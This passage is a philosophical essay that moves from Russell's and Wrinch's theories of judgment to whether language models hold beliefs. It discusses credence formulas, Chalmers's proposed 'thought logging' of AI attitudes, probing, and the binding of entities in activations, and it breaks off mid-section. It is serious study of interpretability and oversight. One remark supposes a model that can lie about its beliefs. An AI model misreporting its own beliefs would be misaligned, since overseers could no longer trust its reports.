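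Suppose Emilia judges that if Desdemona loves Cassio, then Othello is jealous. She need not believe either part. On the simplest version of Russell's theory, judging relates Emilia to five objects: Desdemona, loving, Cassio, Othello and jealousy (treated here as a property of one person). But judging that Desdemona loves Cassio *and* Othello is jealous would relate her to the same five objects.

Wrinch's solution, which Felappi, in *Judgment in Dorothy Wrinch (1894–1976)*, sets out for a similar example, adds two more items. One is the form of the whole conditional. The other, which Wrinch called the evaluator, assigns an object to each blank in the form. In Emilia's case they are:

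Form: if x has R to y, then z has f.

Evaluator: x = Desdemona, R = loving, y = Cassio, z = Othello, f = jealousy.

Her judgment is then

J(Emilia, Desdemona, loving, Cassio, Othello, jealousy, the form, the evaluator).

If Emilia judges instead that Desdemona loves Cassio and Othello is jealous, the evaluator stays the same but the form becomes "x has R to y, and z has f". For the judgment that Desdemona loves Cassio if Othello is jealous, the form is "if z has f, then x has R to y". For the judgment that Othello is jealous if Cassio loves Desdemona, the form is the original one, but the evaluator assigns Cassio to x and Desdemona to y. All these judgments have the same five objects, and Wrinch can tell them apart without making either half of the conditional an object of Emilia's judgment.

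For general judgments Wrinch added operators, which apply to forms whether or not some of their blanks have been filled. To judge that somebody loves Cassio, Othello would assign loving to R and Cassio to y in "x has R to y", and apply an operator meaning "some" to the remaining blank, x. He could then judge that all Venetian wives deceive their husbands by judging that it is not the case that some Venetian wife does not deceive her husband. None of these wives has to be an object of his judgment, which explains how his belief can be about wives he has never heard of.

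Wrinch's additions also help with a problem that Russell left unsolved in 1913. He had used position relations to say who loves whom, but then Othello's belief contained "there is" and "and", and Russell had no account of beliefs containing these words. We can now combine his idea with hers:

Form: there is a complex c such that x has P to c and y has Q to c.

Evaluator: x = Desdemona, P = having the lover's position, y = Cassio, Q = having the beloved's position.

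For the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona, we exchange the two people in the evaluator. We need the position relations because the simpler form "x has R to y" has a first and a second blank but doesn't specify that the first is for the lover. With these relations, the two beliefs differ, and each corresponds to the right fact.

On this account, even an ordinary belief has a great many ingredients. Wrinch thought this quite conceivable and said that we shouldn't judge the theory by its simplicity. A more serious worry is that the evaluator seems to be another ingredient. Russell's critics asked how Desdemona, loving and Cassio fit into the form, and the evaluator specifies how. But we can then ask what applies the evaluator to the form, since a person could have both in mind and judge nothing. Wrinch could answer that judging itself applies the evaluator, so no further ingredient is needed.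 This answer stops the regress, but when Emilia applies her evaluator to her form, she gets the whole proposition that if Desdemona loves Cassio, then Othello is jealous.

Wrinch did not think that her account brought in a proposition. She wrote that a form is only "a few blank spaces with a bare logical structure uniting them". This is fair, since a form with blanks is neither true nor false. But a form together with an evaluator for all its blanks determines exactly one thing that could be true or false.

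### What may go in the blanks

Wrinch ruled out judgments of nonsense by giving each blank in a form a type, so that only a relation can fill the place for R. In the version of the theory without forms, she placed the same restriction on judging itself. Either way, Othello can't judge Desdemona, Iago and Cassio, since none of them is a relation, and he can't put loving in the place for the lover and Desdemona in the place for the relation.

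Griffin objects that a theory of judgment should allow people to judge nonsense, because they do. A paranoid man might believe that prime numbers are persecuting him or that a teapot sneered at him. Felappi replies that the types in *Principia Mathematica* separate individuals from their properties and relations, and these from properties and relations at higher levels. People and teapots are both individuals, so "The teapot sneered at him" is false but makes sense, and Wrinch's theory lets the man believe it.

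Samuel Lebens, who defended the multiple relation theory in *Bertrand Russell and the Nature of Propositions* (2017), makes much the same distinction between what can and cannot be believed. According to Felappi, he thinks that nobody could believe "bla-bla-bla", but somebody could believe that his toothbrush is trying to kill him. This seems right, because we can say what would have to happen for the toothbrush belief to be true, however unlikely it is.

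Lebens has a different worry about relying on types. In a theory of types, a relation belongs to a higher type than the things it relates. Believing would have to be one type above loving when Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, and higher still when he believes something about relations between relations. But a single relation can't have more than one type. Felappi suggests that Wrinch would have accepted different judging relations for different types, or denied that judging falls under the theory of types at all. Anyone who accepts different relations has to explain why they are all judging, as Russell had to when he let the number of terms vary.

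Trueman brings the same argument against this restriction as against structured propositions. If only a working verb can exclude Iago, and such a verb needs a name on each side, Othello's judgment becomes

Judges(Othello, Desdemona loves Cassio),

and he is related to a whole proposition again.

Wrinch had considered an objection like this. She agreed that a verb working as a verb would bind Desdemona and Cassio into a unity, but denied that the verb works this way in a judgment. She thought anyone convinced by the objection had a "lingering belief in the unity of propositions". So in 1919 she defended the view Russell had given up a year earlier, that loving can be an ordinary constituent of a belief. Trueman can't just assume that the verb must bind. But if loving is an ordinary constituent, we would like to know why another ordinary constituent, such as Iago, can't replace it, and "because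 of their types" comes close to repeating that he can't.

Felappi offers Wrinch a better answer, on which loving occurs in the judgment with its two places empty, and the evaluator assigns Desdemona and Cassio to these places without filling them. Similarly, a blank cheque with a note of the amount attached is not yet a cheque for ten pounds. Loving would then occur as something that needs a lover and a beloved, but without relating Desdemona to Cassio, as Russell wanted in 1918. Iago has no such places to which an evaluator could assign anybody. This is probably the best version of the theory, although, as Felappi says, Wrinch did not explain how a type can restrict what fills a space that is merely blank.

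### Propositions made out of attitudes

Russell denied that propositions exist but admitted that we have to say we believe them. Friederike Moltmann tries to explain why this way of talking works. She keeps the relation between Othello and the constituents of his belief, and derives propositions from it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moltmann holds that what we call propositions are "attitudinal objects". Three things determine such an object: a kind of attitude, an ordered sequence of constituents, and an agent or a kind of agent. For Othello's belief we could write

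f(believing, ⟨Desdemona, loving, Cassio⟩, Othello).

This object exists if and only if Othello stands in the relation of believing to Desdemona, loving and Cassio. Its existence therefore depends on Othello's state of mind, not on whether Desdemona loves Cassio, so the theory allows for false belief.

Two people can also have different attitudes to the same thing, as when Othello believes what Emilia denies. Because these attitudes differ, neither can be what Othello and Emilia have in common. Moltmann replaces both attitudes with a weaker one, entertaining, and replaces the particular person with a kind of agent. The common object is then, roughly, that some agent of this kind entertains Desdemona, loving and Cassio.

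The sequence ⟨Desdemona, loving, Cassio⟩ differs from ⟨Cassio, loving, Desdemona⟩, so Moltmann can distinguish Othello's two possible beliefs. But coming first in a sequence doesn't make someone the lover. According to the encyclopedia, an attitudinal object gets its main semantic features from the sequence. If the sequence is true or false by itself, Othello could simply have been related to it. If it isn't, his attitude has to determine that the first person is the lover, and we need to know how.

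A sequence can also have any members, including Desdemona, Iago and Cassio in that order, so Moltmann has to say which sequences are suitable. Something in the sequence would have to distinguish beliefs containing "if" from beliefs containing "and". Wrinch's types and forms could meet both requirements, but then Moltmann's theory would have the same unexplained parts as Wrinch's.

Truths that nobody ever entertains, such as the one about the number of grains of sand on the beach in Cyprus, are a difficulty for Moltmann because there are no attitudinal objects to identify them with. Oddly, the general claim that there was some number of grains may then be true, and somebody may have entertained it, even though no true proposition exists that gives the number.

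Moltmann could answer with Prior's variables, which stand in the place of sentences. They let us say that some truths are never entertained, and we need not suppose that these truths are objects. Attitudinal objects would then be needed only where somebody has an attitude, so the objection is less damaging than it first appears. But if we understand such variables, we could also use one in "Othello believes that p", which would leave less reason to analyse his belief as a relation to constituents.

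### Predicating as an act

Van der Schaar remarks that Peter Hanks, who reads Wittgenstein's objection as one about unity, modeled his own theory on Russell's. In *Propositional Content* (2015), Hanks starts with what people do when they judge. When Othello judges that Cassio is handsome, he predicates handsomeness of Cassio. Hanks compares this to sorting. If we are putting red marbles in one box and I put a green one there, I have made a mistake. Similarly, Othello's act is true if Cassio is handsome and false if he is not. The proposition that Cassio is handsome is a type of act, which Othello and Roderigo can both perform.

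Scott Soames developed a related theory in *What Is Meaning?* (2010). He and Hanks both think that what a person judges gets its unity from the act of predicating. Russell had said that believing is the cement that joins Othello to the objects, but he did not say what believing does to them. Hanks and Soames can also say that there is one thing that Othello and Roderigo both believe, which Russell had to deny.

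Othello can predicate loving of Desdemona and Cassio although she doesn't love Cassio. He can't predicate Iago of them, because there is no such thing as sorting people according to whether they Iago each other. This explains why judging nonsense is impossible instead of just forbidding it, although the explanation relies on our understanding of what could be so. An act theorist can say that in general beliefs, Othello predicates something of a property. If he believes that all Venetian wives deceive their husbands, he takes deceiving one's husband to be a property that every Venetian wife has.

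The order of the constituents is a little harder to explain. "Predicating loving of Desdemona and Cassio" describes both of the judgments Othello could make, that Desdemona loves Cassio and that Cassio loves Desdemona. These are plausibly two different acts, as Emilia's introductions were. But the obvious way to specify which one Othello performs is to say that he takes Desdemona to love Cassio.

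Conditional judgments cause more trouble. When Emilia judges that if Desdemona loves Cassio, then Othello is jealous, she does not take Desdemona to love Cassio. If predicating is like putting a marble in a box, it seems she can't have predicated loving of Desdemona and Cassio. Yet the "if" part must have the same content as the judgment that Desdemona loves Cassio, or Emilia could not combine that judgment with the conditional to conclude that Othello is jealous.

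Hanks replies that the predication occurs but the context cancels it. An actor who shouts on stage that the house is on fire has not told the audience to leave. Similarly, when Emilia thinks the "if" part, she performs the same type of act as Othello, but in a setting where it doesn't commit her to anything.

Without the commitment, it is hard to see what remains of the act. If Emilia has still sorted Desdemona with the people who love Cassio, she has made a mistake, even though her conditional judgment may be correct. If she has not sorted Desdemona at all, Hanks has to explain what she did and why it is the same type of act as Othello's. The comparison with the actor doesn't settle this, because the actor's words already have a meaning off the stage, while Hanks wants predication to explain where meaning comes from.

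Soames avoids the problem by making predication neutral. Predicating loving of Desdemona and Cassio is only entertaining the thought that she loves him, and judging requires endorsing it as well. Emilia can therefore predicate without committing herself. Hanks thinks a neutral act couldn't be true or false, because someone who takes no position on how things are can't get anything right or wrong. Soames can say the act represents Desdemona as loving Cassio whether or not anybody endorses it. But such an act is very close to what Russell called understanding in 1913, and he never managed to explain how understanding combines its objects.

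Wrinch has an advantage here. On her theory, Emilia makes a single judgment with a single conditional form, and she never predicates loving of Desdemona and Cassio, so there is no predication to cancel.

Act theories also face the objection that some truths have never been entertained. An act theorist can reply that a type of act may exist even if nobody performs it, like a dance step that nobody has danced. But a type that exists without any thinkers looks a lot like one of Frege's abstract objects. It would also be true even if nobody had got anything right, whereas Hanks explains the truth of propositions by the truth of what people do.

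### The person who judges

Van der Schaar thinks these problems come from Russell's approach. He described judging from the outside, as a relation between a person and some objects, with the person as one more term. In 1913 he analysed understanding in the same way, with U in place of J, and did not explain how it differs from judging.

She contrasts this with what Othello does when he says "Desdemona loves Cassio". He puts something forward as true, ought to have grounds for it, and has to withdraw it if he finds out that he was wrong. He is not talking about himself or describing an event in his mind. Frege's logical notation marks a judgment in this sense with a stroke that does not name anyone. Van der Schaar concludes that we have to explain this first-person use of "Desdemona loves Cassio" before we can analyse the report that Othello believes it.

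Her criticism applies to Wrinch and Moltmann as much as to Russell, since they too treat the believer as one term among others. It applies less to Hanks, because on his view a person who predicates something normally commits herself to its being so. However, a theory of belief has to cover more than what I do when I assert something. Othello still believes that Desdemona loves Cassio when he is asleep, so even Hanks needs to add something about what Othello is disposed to judge. The theory also has to allow for other people's reports of Othello's belief, which must be about him and not about the person reporting it.

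Van der Schaar's point about the order of explanation is harder to reject. It also supports the claim about reports, because Emilia can't report Othello's belief unless she understands "Desdemona loves Cassio" herself.

### A recipe for the sentence

Hanks and Soames openly rebuild the whole proposition as a type of act. Moltmann rebuilds it as an object that exists only when somebody has the right attitude. All three reject Frege's order of explanation, on which the proposition comes first and the believer second, but they still end up with something that is true or false as a whole.

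Of these philosophers, only Wrinch might do without the whole proposition. Her analysis of Emilia's judgment is a list of names, none of which is true or false by itself. Someone who heard the list and knew how evaluators work could find out exactly what Emilia believes, which was not possible with any of Russell's lists. Wrinch's list therefore counts against the claim that only a complete sentence can spell out a belief.

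But the hearer finds out what Emilia believes by putting "Desdemona" for x, "loves" for "has R to" and so on, which gives "If Desdemona loves Cassio, then Othello is jealous". Wrinch's list is a set of instructions for building this sentence, and a person who couldn't understand the sentence would not know what Emilia believes. We also had to use a sentence with blanks, "if x has R to y, then z has f", to say which form was on the list. We could name the form instead, say "Form 12", but then we would have to explain the name to anyone who had not seen the sentence with blanks.

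## What must be true of an AI system for it to believe that something is so?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. If someone asks one for the capital of France and it answers "Paris", we might say that the model believes that Paris is the capital of France. This report contains a complete sentence, but someone who looked inside the model would find numbers instead of that sentence. The model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developers adjusted during training. The network computes further numbers, called activations, as it processes a text.

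The claim that a belief report must contain the whole proposition is as plausible for a model as it was for Othello, since a list of Paris, France and being a capital wouldn't tell us what the model believes. As before, it doesn't follow that the model has parts corresponding to "Paris", "France" and "is the capital of".

### What a believer needs

On a representational view, a believer must have an internal state that has the right content and plays the right role. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that most theories of content rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it regularly occurs when there are cats around, perhaps under the conditions in which the system evolved or learned. The state's use concerns cats if, for example, it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Chalmers thinks that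 information works well for perception but less well for abstract matters such as democracy, and that use often fits several interpretations.

The role matters because one system might believe that a war has broken out, while another has the goal that one break out. Both represent the same thing, but we would expect them to behave very differently.

A representational view needn't claim that inner states have parts and an order that match those of the proposition. Chalmers mentions a mouse's map-like representation of the places around it. This can be right or wrong about where things are, although it isn't built like a sentence.

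Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett started from behaviour instead. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state their view, called interpretationism, as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. A good explanation has to be fairly simple and make accurate predictions in many different circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is just as simple and predicts more. But a woman's desire for coffee explains why she buys a cup much more simply than the biology of her cells does.

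On this view, the model believes that Paris is the capital of France if the belief explains enough of what it does. It might correct a user who says that the capital is Lyon, and suggest Paris to someone who wants to visit the French parliament. Dispositional views also look to such patterns. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends such a view, calls it "in-between believing" when somebody has only part of the pattern. Chalmers suggests we could say the same of a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, it seems to have a false belief.

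On measurement views, we use propositions to describe beliefs as we use numbers to describe temperatures. A room can be at 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is in the room. The numbers are useful because relations among them match relations among temperatures. The proposition that Paris is the capital of France entails that France has a capital and conflicts with the proposition that Lyon is its capital. A model in the corresponding state will tend to output "yes" when asked whether France has a capital and "no" when asked whether the capital is Lyon. This would explain why a belief report needs a whole sentence, since a list of constituents doesn't entail or contradict anything. But a measurement view doesn't tell us which systems have beliefs, just as a temperature scale doesn't tell us which things have temperatures, so we still need to know what the propositions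 are measuring.

### Libraries and new names

Anyone who denies that language models have beliefs needs another explanation of how they produce so much sensible text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks these models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this idea and then raise a problem for it.

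A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare although the photocopier has no beliefs about him, because the words come from an author who did refer to him. This explanation is harder to apply to a sentence that no human ever wrote. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that copies single words at random from human texts and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They think each word would keep its meaning, but the result would not really be a sentence, because the program has not preserved the "glue" that holds words together. They argue that a language model does preserve it, because it reliably produces intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

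This is the difference between a list and a proposition again, and Lederman and Mahowald don't analyse what the glue is. If they are right, though, a system with no beliefs can produce a new and meaningful sentence, so a model's printing "Paris is the capital of France" is by itself poor evidence that it believes this.

New names are a bigger problem for Gopnik's view. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight" who took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. Probably nobody had called him by this name before, so the model can't have copied the reference from anyone.

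Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt, so its reference doesn't depend on a prompt writer intending it to refer to whomever the text described. They find it more promising to say that the reader's understanding gives the name its reference. But a reader could also understand a sentence that the wind had drawn in the sand, and Lederman and Mahowald don't think such marks mean anything.

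It is simpler to say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. If interpretationism is true, this is direct evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have intentions and beliefs. The conclusion is reasonable but modest. It doesn't much help someone who is sure that belief requires a certain kind of inner state. Also, in 2024 they had illustrated what models could do with new names but had not tested it systematically.

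### Does a belief have to aim at truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that storing information is not enough for belief, since a dictionary contains information about the world but doesn't know anything. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make some of those states beliefs. They answer that a belief is defective if it is false. If you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, you haven't made a mistake, but you have if you believe it.

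Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model, trained only to predict text, generally has no beliefs. Its internal states serve their function if they help it predict the next word, and a simple but false picture of the world might sometimes do this better than a true one. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, for example by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting its weights so that it produces answers they rate highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, being true can become part of the internal states' function, and these states can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the raters actually reward what they themselves believe to be true, and that this needs more discussion.

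On their view, it matters to whether a model has beliefs that developers selected the training text because it was true, rather than the text merely happening to be true. It seems to follow that two models with the same weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, because their histories differ. An interpretationist would find this very odd, since the two models would answer every question in the same way.

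Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (large language models), think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, not people with true beliefs, yet we track the truth at least some of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein were replying to the claim that a model knows nothing because it only predicts words, but their point also weakens Hofweber and colleagues' argument. If human beliefs can have truth as their standard even though evolution rewarded something else, we need to know why a pre-trained model's states can't.

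### Four conditions for an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts belief doesn't require an inner representation. They recommend looking for one anyway, because in 2024 they thought the behaviour of language models was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. The models did not plan far ahead, and it made no sense to pay them for winning bets. Companies have since built agents that act much more independently, so there is now more behaviour to interpret. But researchers can still inspect and change the numbers inside a model in a way they can't with a brain, which was Herrmann and Levinstein's other reason for looking there.

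They propose to look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. The more fully a state meets four conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

The first condition is accuracy. The state should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and should generally be right on subjects where we expect the model to be right. We cannot apply this condition to questions such as whether humans have free will, because we have no agreed answers to check against.

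The second is coherence. A state that marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true should mark "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. It should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and also work for sentences joined by "and".

The third condition, uniformity, is that researchers should be able to read the marks in the same way for cities, numbers and any other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein say this condition is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked the truth differently in different areas would still have beliefs in some sense.

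Finally, the model has to use the state. Suppose researchers change the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, that is some evidence that it was using the mark.

No single condition is enough. A state that marked only what most Westerners believe could look accurate, because many sentences are both true and widely believed in the West. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that one method's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added sentences containing "not". Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a state that marked what is true in some other possible world would be perfectly coherent.

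A model could in principle meet all four conditions without having separate parts that stand for Paris and France, though Herrmann and Levinstein do not say so. The researcher supplies a whole sentence and looks for a mark that goes with it. The conditions therefore test whether the model takes something to be so, but not how it represents it. Still, it is hard to see how a model could remain coherent over very many new sentences if its states had no structure at all.

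### How confident is the model?

Researchers often say how confident a language model is in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that the researchers generally mean this literally. Researchers say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they distinguish this from imitating an expert who gives sensible percentages. The distinction would be pointless if they didn't think models had some confidence to be honest about.

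Researchers might still be wrong. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

If we ask a model how confident it is that Paris is the capital of France, the answer might be 95 percent now and 80 percent a minute later, because the model chooses each word partly at random. We could instead ask it many times what the capital of France is and count how often the answer is "Paris". The count depends on settings chosen by the user, which can make the answers more or less varied. Keeling and Street think suitable settings would avoid this distortion, but they know of no good reason to expect the remaining variation to match the model's confidence.

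The other method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. These are probabilities of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and not of propositions. Hofweber and colleagues try to get from one to the other by considering how the model would continue after "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and ds(p) the total probability of all the ways of saying no. They define the model's credence in p, or its degree of belief, as

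cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model is asked "Is it the case that Paris is the capital of France?" and the ways of saying yes have a total probability of 0.72, while the ways of saying no have 0.08. The remaining 0.20 belongs to replies that do neither, such as a refusal to answer. The model's credence is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9.

Keeling and Street reject a nearly identical formula because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the question. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such replies on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model's expressions of doubt match its credence. This seems a good reason, but it doesn't answer Keeling and Street's other objection. A model may give different probabilities after "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is it true that Paris is the capital of France?", and it seems arbitrary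 to let one wording determine what the model believes. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would not work for a model that can lie.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is so or having it as a goal. He thinks it isn't enough to know which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". This is Russell's problem with lists, in a case where it matters a great deal which proposition the system represents.

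Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", which means building a system that records another system's most important attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log records its goal of winning, its judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, its adoption of the goal of making that move, and the move itself. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that either Paris is the capital of France or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only attitudes that are active at the time, or those that matter most. He expects to find active judgments in a network's activations and stored beliefs in its weights.

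Chalmers adapts the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. In his entries, Lewis writes that Karl believes, to some degree and at some time, the proposition expressed by a certain sentence. Although the sentence is in quotation marks, a reader has to understand it to learn what Karl believes, as with any belief report.

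Chalmers assumes little about what propositions are. He starts from the common view that they consist of concepts, so that the proposition that Paris is the capital of France would contain the concept of Paris. He also allows that a proposition might be a set of possible worlds, in this case the worlds where Paris is the capital of France. Such a set doesn't have Paris or France as a part. On this view, an entry in the log could be true even if nothing in the system corresponded to its separate words. (A well-known drawback of the view is that "2 + 2 = 4" and every other truth of arithmetic would express the same proposition, because they all hold in every possible world.) Chalmers says that his project doesn't require a "language of thought", an inner code made up of sentences.

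Chalmers introduces generalized attitudes to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat can have these attitudes: it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Using generalized attitudes is sensible for engineers who want to predict what a system will do. But a log of them is less informative about belief in the ordinary sense, since it could be entirely correct even if the system believed nothing.

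### Would there be only one correct log?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, uses an argument that goes back to W. V. Quine and Davidson to raise a difficulty for thought logging. Interpretationism holds that a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organization, but several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well. There might then be no unique series of beliefs and desires for the log to record, and its entries would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints that single out one interpretation.

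The abstract gives no example, but we can construct one from Chalmers's chess program. In one log, the program wants to win and judges that the queen move will win, while in a rival log it wants to lose and judges that the move will lose. Both logs explain why it makes the move.

We would normally choose the first log, because the second attributes false beliefs about almost every position to a strong chess program. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition would also support this choice. They connect the condition with Davidson's principle of charity, the principle that an interpreter should assume the other person's beliefs are mostly true. The dispute is then whether charity is part of what belief is, in which case the second log is wrong, or only a rule that interpreters find useful.

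Charity may not settle every case, and the internal facts that Chalmers wants to use may not either. But some of the remaining differences might be harmless, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which can be converted into each other and describe the same temperatures. The objection is serious only if two logs differ on something we care about, such as whether a system aims at a war or merely expects one, and no further fact about the system could decide between them. The same difficulty would arise for people, whom Quine and Davidson were writing about, so if it showed that there is no fact about what a model believes, it would seem to show the same about Othello.

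### What Wittgenstein's argument rules out

Wittgenstein's argument was about how we report judgments, and these papers on AI do not discuss it, so its consequences for AI have to be inferred. The argument does seem to rule out reporting what a model believes by listing the concepts that are active in it.

The argument does not show that the model has no beliefs. As with Ramsey's chicken, someone reporting a belief needs a whole sentence, but the believer need not contain anything with that sentence's structure.

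In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein also held that whatever represents a fact must itself have parts. This would give us a reason to deny that a model has beliefs if its internal states lacked the right structure. But an interpretationist can reject Wittgenstein's claim while agreeing that belief reports need whole sentences.

Wittgenstein's demand that nobody should be able to judge nonsense makes more trouble for Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word after any text, including "Is it the case that this table penholders the book?", so the formula would give a number for this question too. They can reply that they defined credence only for propositions, and that this isn't one, but then we have excluded the nonsense ourselves by choosing which questions to ask, and nothing in the formula explains why the model couldn't believe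 it. An interpretationist can do a little better, because she can ask what the supposed belief would lead the model to do. We can't say what it would be for a table to penholder a book, so we can't say which behaviour the belief would explain, and an interpreter would have no reason to attribute it.

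## Do language models represent whole propositions or only their parts?

Several research groups have inspected the activations of language models to find out whether they record only the things a text mentions or also how the text relates them. A model that recorded only Desdemona, loving and Cassio would have the items on Russell's list but no record of who loves whom. To represent that, it would also need binding, which is whatever in a system records which item fills which role.

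### Adding and multiplying codes

A neural network represents a word or a thing by a vector, which is a row of numbers. Real models use thousands of numbers for each vector, but two are enough to show the problem. Let the codes be

Desdemona = (1, 2)

loving = (2, 0)

Cassio = (3, 1).

Suppose a system represents that Desdemona loves Cassio by adding the three codes, number by number:

(1, 2) + (2, 0) + (3, 1) = (6, 3).

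For the proposition that Cassio loves Desdemona it gets

(3, 1) + (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (6, 3).

The sums are the same because the order of addition makes no difference. A later stage that receives only (6, 3) therefore can't recover who loves whom. Adding codes for the roles doesn't help. If the code for the lover role is (1, 0) and the code for the beloved role is (0, 1), both sums become (7, 4). Russell had the same problem when he added more entries to a list of terms, because the result was still only a list.

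In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each item by the code for its role before adding. We multiply every number in the item's code by every number in the role's code, which gives four numbers, called a tensor product. If Desdemona loves Cassio, we have

Desdemona as lover: (1×1, 1×0, 2×1, 2×0) = (1, 0, 2, 0)

Cassio as beloved: (3×0, 3×1, 1×0, 1×1) = (0, 3, 0, 1)

Sum: (1, 3, 2, 1).

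If Cassio loves Desdemona, we have

Cassio as lover: (3, 0, 1, 0)

Desdemona as beloved: (0, 1, 0, 2)

Sum: (3, 1, 1, 2).

The sums now differ, and a later stage can recover the lover from the first and third numbers. These are (1, 2) in the first case, the code for Desdemona, and (3, 1) in the second, the code for Cassio. Loving no longer needs its own code, because the roles are those of lover and beloved. Russell's position relations likewise determined which relation was involved.

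A system can also keep the items in different places. To represent that Desdemona loves Cassio, it could add the lover's code to Desdemona's in one place, giving (2, 2), and the beloved's code to Cassio's in another, giving (3, 2). If Cassio loves Desdemona, the two places would contain (4, 1) and (1, 3). So addition loses the order only when all the codes go into a single sum. This is relevant to language models because they have separate activations for each word in a text.

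### What probes find

Researchers often use a probe to look for information in a model. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a probe is a separate program that receives some of the model's activations but not the text that produced them. Researchers might train one to predict from the activations whether the text mentions Desdemona. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations carry that information.

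Probes for Desdemona, loving and Cassio could all work perfectly on a model that couldn't tell who loves whom. Sparse auto-encoders, another popular method, have the same limitation. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers discusses a 2024 project that applied one with 34 million units to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded especially to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers accepts that some units may correspond to propositions, but he rules out a unit for every proposition. A record of the active units would mostly list concepts.

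Researchers have also found a direction in the activations of some large models that separates true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with dots on a plane, one for each statement, where the true ones lie further along an arrow. Researchers have made a model treat false statements as true by pushing its activations along this direction.

Here too the researcher supplies the sentence, so the direction doesn't show how the model represents it. A model that marks "Othello killed Desdemona" as true and "Desdemona killed Othello" as false might represent Othello as the killer and Desdemona as the victim, or it might just have stored the two sentences separately.

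*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early attempt to probe for propositions, also started from complete sentences. It tested models on texts about beakers of coloured liquid and on a text adventure game.

 

The researchers wrote each candidate proposition as a sentence, such as one stating the amount and colour of the liquid in a beaker. They ran this sentence through a language model too, and the probe used the result to judge whether the proposition was true in the story. The probe could therefore show that a model had information about the beaker, but the researchers had combined the parts of the proposition themselves.

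A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Chalmers describes a network that researchers trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether a certain square held a black piece. When the researchers changed the activations to match a white piece there, the network made moves that suited the changed board. Such interventions are better evidence that a model uses the information than a probe alone, and most of the work on binding relies on them.

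### Matching marks

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models texts saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. A model that had represented only the two people and the two countries would have to choose between Paris and Bangkok at random.

They proposed that the model gives each name and each country a mark, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France have one mark, and Bob and Thailand have another. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose mark matches his. On their hypothesis, a mark is a vector that the model adds to the code for the item:

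activation at "Alice" = code for Alice + mark 0 for people

activation at "France" = code for France + mark 0 for countries.

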